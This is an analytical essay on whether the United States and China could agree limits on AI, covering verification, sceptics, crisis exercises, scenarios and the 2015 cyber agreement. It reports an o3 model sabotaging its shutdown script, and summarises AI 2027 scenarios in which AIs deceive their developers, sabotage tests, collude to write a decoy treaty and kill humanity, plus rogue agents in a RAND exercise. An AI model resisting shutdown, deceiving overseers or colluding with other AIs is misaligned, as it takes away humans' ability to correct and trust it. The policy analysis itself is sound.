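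In one model, a state can arm in secret while its rival watches for cheating. Suppose that a secret programme costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 30 to the cheat, so cheating brings an average gain of 5. If exposed, the cheat would lose an agreement worth 10. The deal therefore holds only if the chance of exposure is at least 50 percent. A finished weapon would expose the programme, which accounts for 20 percentage points. Monitors must provide the other 30 by catching at least 37.5 percent of the programmes that have not yet produced a weapon. How much inspection a state can safely allow depends on what else the inspectors would learn. If it can only allow inspections that would catch 30 percent of these programmes, no deal is possible, even if both sides want one and neither plans to cheat.

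Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could allow enough inspection to make cheating not worthwhile, so the other side would not need to trust it.

A state may obstruct inspections that would reveal too much, as Iraq did. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Washington's distrust had some basis, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

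The risk a country takes by admitting inspectors depends on what else they would find at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect the risk to be smaller where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. On that basis, inspections should be easier for the United States to accept than for China. But an American data centre may train a company's next model in one hall and run software for banks or the armed forces in another. Cyber conflict adds to the risk because an intruder would want an inspector's plan of the network and its monitoring equipment.

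Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch with its own satellites and spies. To check an agreement on AI, each side would probably have to do some of its watching inside the other's computers. A government might therefore need to keep spying to trust the agreement, and its rival would resent the spying and might mistake it for sabotage.

### The dead zone and the cartel

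The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes many other secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in it. The only real arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

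The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but could not find a way to let the Soviets check. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration warned that inspections could disclose too much about American forces. Yet the two countries signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979, so bad relations cannot fully explain the failures. By then missiles sat in hardened silos and were easy to tell apart from civilian rockets on their launch pads.

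Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can make material for bombs. But it has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why states let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. To check a limit on an advanced model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. They would learn commercial and military secrets from across the economy. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the nuclear agency.

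This argument is strongest against rules about what a model can do or what software a weapon runs. It is weaker against a cap on compute, because inspectors would have to monitor chips and data centers. If they could measure the amount of computing without seeing its content, large training runs would have more in common with nuclear plants than with cyber weapons. Whether they could do so is mainly an engineering question. Politics can also change what governments will accept. Uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

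Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than limit AI itself. Members could put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to keep auditable records of their decisions. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members. The aim is to move weapons out of the dead zone so that governments could negotiate limits on them later.

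The companies would have commercial reasons to join. Buyers pay more for wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's certificate, and large retailers require it. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. An AI company that wanted government contracts might well accept similar conditions.

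It is less clear how the cartel would catch a cheat. An unmarked system could still be military, because a government with something to hide would leave the mark off. The missile silos worked because both armies wanted hardened silos for their own protection. An army has no such reason to label its software, and a label could help an enemy choose which networks to attack. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat, and they think the cartel could work only if a secret lead were brief and brought no large advantage. Restraint works under similar conditions in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so the cartel is no easier to achieve if the race has a very large prize.

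### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not seek any agreement. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect that American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear treaties.

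In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can work even if both states intend to cheat, as long as each would notice the other's violations and respond. But sceptics can point to the Treaty of Versailles, when the other powers knew about Germany's violations and did nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and the paused sanctions over Salt Typhoon fit that pattern. Common rules for AI would therefore need a response to violations that leaders would actually carry out, which better inspections would not provide. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

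Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They are right about a cap on training, because the leader would have to stop at the cap while the follower caught up. Trump made much the same point in September. But if a hurried race endangers both countries, the leader might reasonably give up part of its lead for more safety. It is also common for a party to seek an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, and that the Nixon administration did so with the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

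Dodge and Hochberg's strongest argument is that AI is a general capability and cannot be counted like missiles. The same model could write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in it. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about inspecting models. The argument is less convincing when Dodge and Hochberg extend it to chips and electricity, which they say inspections and ceilings cannot cover. They would instead have the United States and its allies keep chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing away from China, but that also depends on knowing where chips are and who is using them.

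Dodge and Hochberg admit that the West's control over advanced chips is incomplete. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Denying China chips could therefore give the United States several years of bargaining power, but they want the country to move as fast as possible rather than bargain. Yet they describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. If they take that danger seriously, they need more than chip controls, which do nothing about the risks that American companies run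 by hurrying.

### Interest and suspicion in China

Chinese specialists make the sceptics' complaint in reverse. In June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, researchers at Tsinghua University published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Xiao Qian writes that Washington has turned AI into a race to win and uses national security to justify export controls and investment restrictions. She argues that if each government treats every advance by the other as a threat, cooperation on safety becomes difficult just when both need it most.

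She still wants that cooperation. She worries most that governments will mistake technical failures for attacks as AI systems become more autonomous. She supports better communication about serious incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima promise on human control, and suggests extending it to other strategic weapons. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects little transparency about nuclear weapons soon. He would begin with principles and informal meetings between experts.

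These scholars' views do not show what the Chinese military would accept. Xi's public statements are friendlier but vaguer. On 16 July 2026 he called for measures to prevent AI risks, according to GCSP. Sceptics can reply that a country planning to cheat would also speak warmly about safety. But a country planning to use a treaty to slow its rival would presumably also offer inspections, or at least press hard for limits on training. Xiao and colleagues propose talks, warnings and human control of weapons, which would hardly slow American companies, so a country with that plan would have little reason to propose them. For the same reason, accepting these proposals would give Washington little evidence of whether Beijing would honour a rule that required it to give something up.

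GCSP argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that a shared instinct for survival could be enough to bring the two sides together. It notes that states with opposing worldviews have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. These precedents are a good reason to expect negotiations, but a state that secretly breaks an ozone agreement gains no military advantage over its neighbours. Nuclear proliferation is a closer comparison, but most countries in that case agreed not to build weapons they did not yet have.

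### Which rules could both sides accept?

If these arguments are right, states are most likely to accept rules that they would gain little by breaking, or whose violations are visible from outside. The Lima rule on nuclear launches gives neither side much reason to cheat, and in Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors do not have to catch violations that bring no gain. The rule concerns who decides to launch, so it does not matter that AI is a general capability. The rule also would not slow the leader or help the follower.

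This rule escapes the objections partly because it requires so little of states. It could also become harder to keep. A government that feared a surprise attack would kill its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate without them. It would then gain a lot by breaking the rule, and nobody could check whether it had. States would face that difficulty sooner under a wider rule that also kept AI out of early warning, since AI might help them detect an attack.

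States can sometimes limit a technology that they cannot inspect by banning only what everyone can see. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield but not their production. A ban on attacking power grids with AI agents would have a similar advantage, since a blackout is obvious. But soldiers who were gassed usually knew which army was opposite them, while the victims of a cyberattack may not know for months who was responsible. They may also be unable to tell whether an AI agent or a human ran the attack. It would therefore be better to ban attacks on power grids by any means, which would avoid arguments about whether AI was involved. Even this broader ban would not stop a state from breaking into a grid's systems and waiting to attack.

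Bessent's rule about humans in major military decisions is also a use rule, but states are much less likely to accept it. An army that let machines choose targets could react faster than one that waited for an officer, so each state would have a strong reason to cheat. Compliance might depend on a single software setting, and inspectors would have to read the code of a working weapon to check it. No government is likely to allow that, and a hacker who stole the inspectors' notes would learn how to attack the weapon.

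A cap on training compute gives states even more reason to cheat if they believe that winning the race would bring lasting power. It could still be worth attempting because it would reduce the danger of the race itself. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to fear the race more than they feared losing it, and inspectors would have to be able to detect a large training run quickly without learning what the model was for. In late 2026 the American president was publicly refusing to slow down, so the first condition was not met, whatever Beijing believed.

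## What do scenarios and crisis exercises suggest would happen under attack?

A government hit by a large AI-run cyberattack would have to decide how to treat its rivals before it knew whether any of them was responsible. No agreement on AI has yet been through such an attack. The closest substitutes are crisis exercises, in which people play officials facing an invented emergency, and written scenarios, which describe in detail how AI might develop. Both are useful for finding decisions that nobody has prepared for and steps in a plan that depend on luck, but neither is a good guide to how likely an outcome is.

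### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response.

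In the first turn, players faced a cyberattack that had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and the players were not told who was behind the attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried it out. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

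The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war, and the United States would have to move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to work together at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Each response made sense if the players had identified the right culprit, but the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on securing computer networks.

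If Washington mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war. Mistaking a Chinese attack for an accident would mean sharing details of its damaged networks with the attacker. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because the players feared further attacks. They said that uncertainty about what was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a government that did not know the culprit would not necessarily be cautious.

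The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give the government time without accusing anyone, although the players doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. Isolating data centres could also disrupt a shared set of AI rules. If an agreement relied on readings from chips in those centres, China might see American monitoring stop in the middle of a crisis.

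By the second turn, players in all four sessions considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for this kind of threat. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is, at least on paper, close to what they wanted. But players in one session pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so a channel that used ordinary networks might fail when the governments needed it.

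Learning that an AI had acted alone would not settle who was to blame either. The players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether their release was an accident. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, Washington would still have to decide whether Beijing was a fellow victim or had been reckless. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency too, but Beijing could easily mistake such preparations for retaliation.

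The exercise probably made cooperation look easier than it would be. Players received confirmation of the culprit after one game week, while Britain and the United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. Nobody played China, so the players who wanted Beijing's help couldn't find out whether a Chinese government under the same attack, and perhaps suspecting the Americans, would have given it.

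Four sessions are also too few to estimate how often a real administration would retaliate, and RAND chose a crisis about losing control of AI and made small changes to it between runs. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. But players in every session asked for better attribution, even though the third group had one official among its 12 players and all 11 players in the fourth were officials. The conflict between the responses is the most reliable result of the exercise, because it comes from the responses themselves and depends little on who was in the room.

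### The same news, opposite advice

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a RAND series. Girven, writing for the team that runs it, reports 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player-hours, and says the aim is to prepare for crises, not predict them.

In Two Moonshots, another scenario in the series, players' responses depended heavily on what they already believed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs in another report titled *Infinite Potential*. Players first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some advantage in return for an entente with Beijing. Players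 who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

They had all received the same briefing. A crisis might therefore change policy less than its size suggests, because leaders would interpret it through their existing opinions.

Most of these players were American. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by a government, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. A government that had backed such a model might have to explain to its neighbours why criminals were using it to attack them. These sessions add European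 players, but they do not show how Chinese officials would behave.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a wargame with 214 national security experts to compare the decisions of humans and language models. A group that large lets researchers count how often people choose each option, while RAND's smaller sessions are better for hearing why.

### Forty-three races to advanced AI

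Players in the RAND exercises advise one government, while those in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, compete against each other. Intelligence Rising therefore shows more about what happens to an agreement once somebody can break it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to pursue, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' choices at once.

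Hacking was widespread in these games, especially for espionage. In all of them, teams commonly stole algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Teams were also dishonest about agreements. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids it to advance AI further until it completes safety research, then keeps advancing AI in secret.

Governments reacted slowly while companies moved quickly, so agreements often came too late. The two states began to negotiate under time pressure, when one side was close to the most advanced AI in the game, and they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did draft a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict.

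The format of the game probably explains part of this. By Telser's reasoning, players who know the game is nearly over lose little by cheating, because few future benefits remain. But a real government that expected its rival to gain decisive power within months would be in a similar position. These results are a poor guide to agreements made early in a race, but more useful for those made at the last moment.

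The best outcomes came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually agreed on rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide the ending, because the technical problem of making AI safe might remain unsolved. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that an agreement has to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In terms of RAND's model of the race, such a guarantee would narrow the gap between winning and losing, because the loser would still keep its own government.

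A session in Paris, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, went much worse. Its 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Later in the game, no team was spending anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity.

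This ending mostly reflects the game's rules. TIME notes that the designers believe very powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous, and that they built this belief into the game. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, wanted the players to leave with a "visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. The study of the 43 games reports a similar limitation. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up what they remembered, and they had standard records for only 17 games. Most sessions took place in Britain, in the United States or online, and none of the listed locations is in China.

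The players' lies about agreements are more informative than the disasters, because the rules allowed lying but didn't require it. The amount of hacking is harder to interpret, because each team had a score for "cyber power", which gave players a reason to use it.

Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started a series of scenario exercises in the White House Situation Room, in which officials from several departments played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

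### How rivals reach a deal on paper

A written scenario can cover more time than a two-hour exercise, including the negotiations and the first years of a treaty. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The United States and China make a deal in both of its endings.

In the "slowdown" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain discovers that its most advanced AI has been deceiving it. The company shuts the system down and builds safer ones, losing its lead over DeepCent, its Chinese rival. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, and by December 2027 China fears it will never catch up. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. The talks fail because neither side wants to appear to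 give in and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance.

The two countries are sabotaging each other throughout these talks. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the precautions China takes against them are slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. At a summit in June, the Americans warn that DeepCent's newest AI is secretly pursuing its own goals and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines, and the AI passes. The Americans reply that the AI may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall. This is one of the most believable parts of the story, since a country that has been hacked by its rival for months has good reason to refuse that rival access to its best model.

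The breakthrough comes in July, when the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government. It and the American AI divide the resources of outer space between themselves and write a decoy treaty for the public. To enforce both deals, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every chip, because once most chips run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

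The story does not explain well enough why Beijing accepts this. In June it refuses to let the Americans examine its AI, but a month later it agrees to rebuild its computer industry around hardware that an American AI helped to design. Its own AI recommends the treaty, and the story relies on that AI being superhumanly persuasive. Beijing's suspicion turns out to be justified. The treaty prevents a war but eventually leads to the fall of the Communist Party, which Beijing's AI systems help to overthrow around 2030.

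In the other ending, the companies race on, and the two countries build up enormous arsenals before agreeing in 2029 to stop. They use the same method, jointly designing an AI, Consensus-1, and replacing their chips under international monitoring. Both countries' AIs are secretly working against humans, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. The monitors oversee the chip replacement correctly, but nobody can tell them the new AI's goals. A treaty can therefore pass its inspections and still fail if they don't cover the AI's goals.

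In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, which its announcement calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the deal comes in the late 2020s, after several alarms like the one Mythos caused in 2026. In the scenario, the American president realises that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down alone, and proposes joint regulation.

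The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. By the scenario's estimate, this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent. But some of the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, so an agreement reached suddenly in a crisis would begin without it.

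The scenario gives reasons for China to agree. China shares many American worries about AI, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The leading country might refuse because a tie would end its advantage, as American sceptics of arms control point out. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the United States makes only good choices. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably.

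Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is a little over 6 percent a year if the risk is constant.

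| Scenario | What brings the deal | What holds it | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A secret offer from China's AI during an arms race | A jointly designed AI on chips that run nothing else | Beijing accepts chips that an American AI helped to design, a month after refusing to let Americans examine its own AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Both countries are heavily armed and fear war | The same method | Both governments trust an AI whose goals they cannot check |
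| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Repeated alarms about powerful models | Joint control of chips and audited data centres | American leaders choose restraint while ahead |

None of these deals follows directly from a deadly cyberattack. In *AI 2027*, months of sabotage fail to bring the countries together, and hacking is no longer part of the story once they sign the treaty. The scenario is therefore little help in judging whether an agreement could survive continued attacks.

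### Would a severe shock make agreement likelier?

*Introducing Plan A* relies on the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens only in a crisis, and that the people who succeed are those with a plausible plan ready. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly expects that some ideas that seem infeasible now will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. The Mythos alarm of 2026 partly supports this, since talks and an incident channel followed it, but it led to no limit on development.

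For a disaster to produce an agreement, several things have to happen in order. Both governments must conclude that AI itself was the danger, and each must see that the other agrees. They must be able to talk before either retaliates. Someone must have terms ready that both could accept. Finally, their fear has to last until inspections are working.

The coordination game described earlier shows why the first step matters. If each side expects to lose 3 from a race, a state should hold back only when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the chance at 40 percent, so it races. A disaster then convinces it that it should expect to lose 5, which lowers the threshold to 25 percent. If it still puts the chance at 40 percent, it will now hold back. But if it blames the rival for the disaster and lowers its estimate to 10 percent, it will keep racing,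 even though it considers the race more dangerous than before.

A disaster can frighten governments but also make winning look more valuable. In RAND's model with the earlier prizes, accelerating alone is worth 16 to a country, so a disaster that raised the shared harm of racing from 10 to 18 would make mutual restraint possible. But if the attack also showed how powerful AI weapons had become, and leaders valued winning at 120 instead of 100, accelerating alone would be worth 20 and both countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

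An attack would be most likely to bring the United States and China together if it hurt both and they could quickly establish that neither had ordered it. In Robot Insurgency, the players wanted to cooperate in the second turn, which met these conditions, but seriously considered that they might be at war in the first, which did not. A shock that hit only one country would be even more dangerous, particularly if the other appeared to benefit. Mazarr notes that great powers fearing subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, and in Intelligence Rising the losing side in a race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

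Even when both governments draw the right lesson, they may have little time to act on it. In some Intelligence Rising games, governments took strong action on AI safety early on and then turned to other goals. If the monitoring technology takes a year or two to prepare, inspections would begin after much of the alarm had faded. A government could reduce this risk by preparing the technology and draft terms beforehand, but it would have to pay for them while the danger still seemed remote.

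## Did earlier agreements on cyber operations change what states did?

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would steal company secrets for commercial gain. Their agreement offers evidence of how governments treat a real promise about hacking, which exercises and scenarios cannot provide. Chinese hacking of American companies fell steeply, but most of the fall came before the two presidents met, and by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

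### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. In the official record of the Obama administration (2015), the president called the agreement a "common understanding", and it never became a treaty.

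The rule still allowed spying for the state's own purposes. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) notes that this included targeting government secrets held by private contractors. The theft of American personnel files, revealed earlier that year, would not have broken the rule. *A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai) adds that the rule might not cover attacks on companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses, since national security could be the motive.

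Officially, neither side gave anything up, because both denied stealing commercial secrets. China probably signed because of American pressure, which had been building for more than two years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report tracing years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and anyone who profited from their thefts. That summer, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and officials under the order. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

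The presidents also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They agreed to set up a hotline for problems with these requests and a group of senior experts to discuss rules for states. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, thought the duty to answer requests mattered because Beijing could no longer ignore American evidence, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (2017).

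The arrangements for cooperation worked, but slowly. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) says that ministers first met in December 2015 and agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should reply. Officials from both countries held a joint crisis exercise in April 2016. The department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that in June the two sides settled the hotline's procedures and decided to share more samples of malicious software. China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August that the hotline was running, eleven months after the presidents agreed to it. At the same pace, the AI incident channel of September 2026 would open in August 2027.

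### An accusation within a month

On 19 October 2015, CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to hack seven of its American customers, five technology companies and two drug companies, since the announcement of the agreement. Its timeline showed 11 attempts, the first on 26 September, before Xi had left the country (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). CrowdStrike's software blocked all of them. The company argued that these targets were useful mainly for stealing trade secrets, which would put the attempts within the agreement's ban.

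FireEye, a rival security company, was watching Chinese groups over the same three weeks and called it "premature" to conclude that this was economic espionage. Alperovitch told eWEEK that CrowdStrike had no specific information on the chain of command, so it could not say whether anyone in Beijing had approved the attempts. On a customer's network, hackers who had not yet heard about the new policy or were working for themselves would have looked much the same as hackers acting on orders.

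The Obama administration declined to comment on CrowdStrike's conclusions and said it would press China to keep its commitments. Six weeks later the ministers held their first meeting as planned. The agreement survived a public accusation of cheating in its first month. The conditions were easy, though, because the hackers got nothing and the White House had just risked some of its credibility on the deal.

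### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected others. The data came from FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and its security products, so it covered FireEye's customers, not the whole economy.

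The table shows the monthly counts alongside events. Some of the figures come from MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

| Date | Active compromises in the month | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant publicly blames a Chinese army unit |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | Three months after Obama raised hacking with Xi in California |
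| Mid-2014 | Decline begins in earnest | The United States charges five officers; Xi sets up a military cyber research centre |
| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | Washington prepares sanctions |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 | Eight months after the agreement |

Monthly counts this high would soon add up to more than 262, so they must include earlier break-ins that were still active. A group that stayed in one network for a year would appear in twelve monthly counts. The fall could mean that Chinese groups broke into fewer networks, that victims removed them sooner, or both.

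Nearly all of the fall came before the agreement. The count dropped by about 60 between the peak and the start of September 2015, and after that it could have dropped by at most 10 more. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

Other experts doubted that one company could see enough to judge whether Chinese hacking had fallen. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, Oren Falkowitz, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, called FireEye's data a small sample. But FireEye's customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies. The director of the NSA, who had far better sources, testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined, and the head of the CIA said much the same that summer. FireEye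 also had no commercial reason to invent the fall, which its executives blamed when the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff.

### Why the break-ins fell

The two main explanations for the long decline in FireEye's count are American pressure and Chinese military reform, and the dates fit both. Xi took charge of a new internet security body in February 2014, the Justice Department charged the five officers in May, and Xi set up the military's cyber research centre in June. The decline began at about the same time. Publicity alone does not seem to have been enough, because the count kept rising for months after the Mandiant report and Obama's complaint to Xi.

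Many of the hackers may have been earning money on the side. Segal, who wrote the American part of an Australian study of the agreement, found that army hackers had been using state equipment after hours to steal for private profit, according to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018). In charging the officers, American prosecutors alleged that a state-owned company "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Xi was already running a campaign against corruption and wanted the army to concentrate on preparing for war. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. On this view, the United States cancelled sanctions in return for something Xi was already doing.

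Evidence from other countries is mixed. FireEye reported a decline across the United States and 25 other countries combined, which would fit a cause inside China. But the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal and Laskai also report that attacks in Southeast Asia increased while those on the United States were falling. China evidently still had plenty of capable hackers, and someone seems to have decided that hacking American companies now caused too much trouble, at least diplomatically.

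The hackers may also have become harder to catch. China was moving commercial espionage from the army to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more skilled. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017) admits that FireEye, where he was chief intelligence strategist, could have missed some of this espionage. But he argues that theft on the earlier scale could not have continued without any security company or victim noticing. That seems right, but a smaller number of well-chosen thefts could do as much economic damage.

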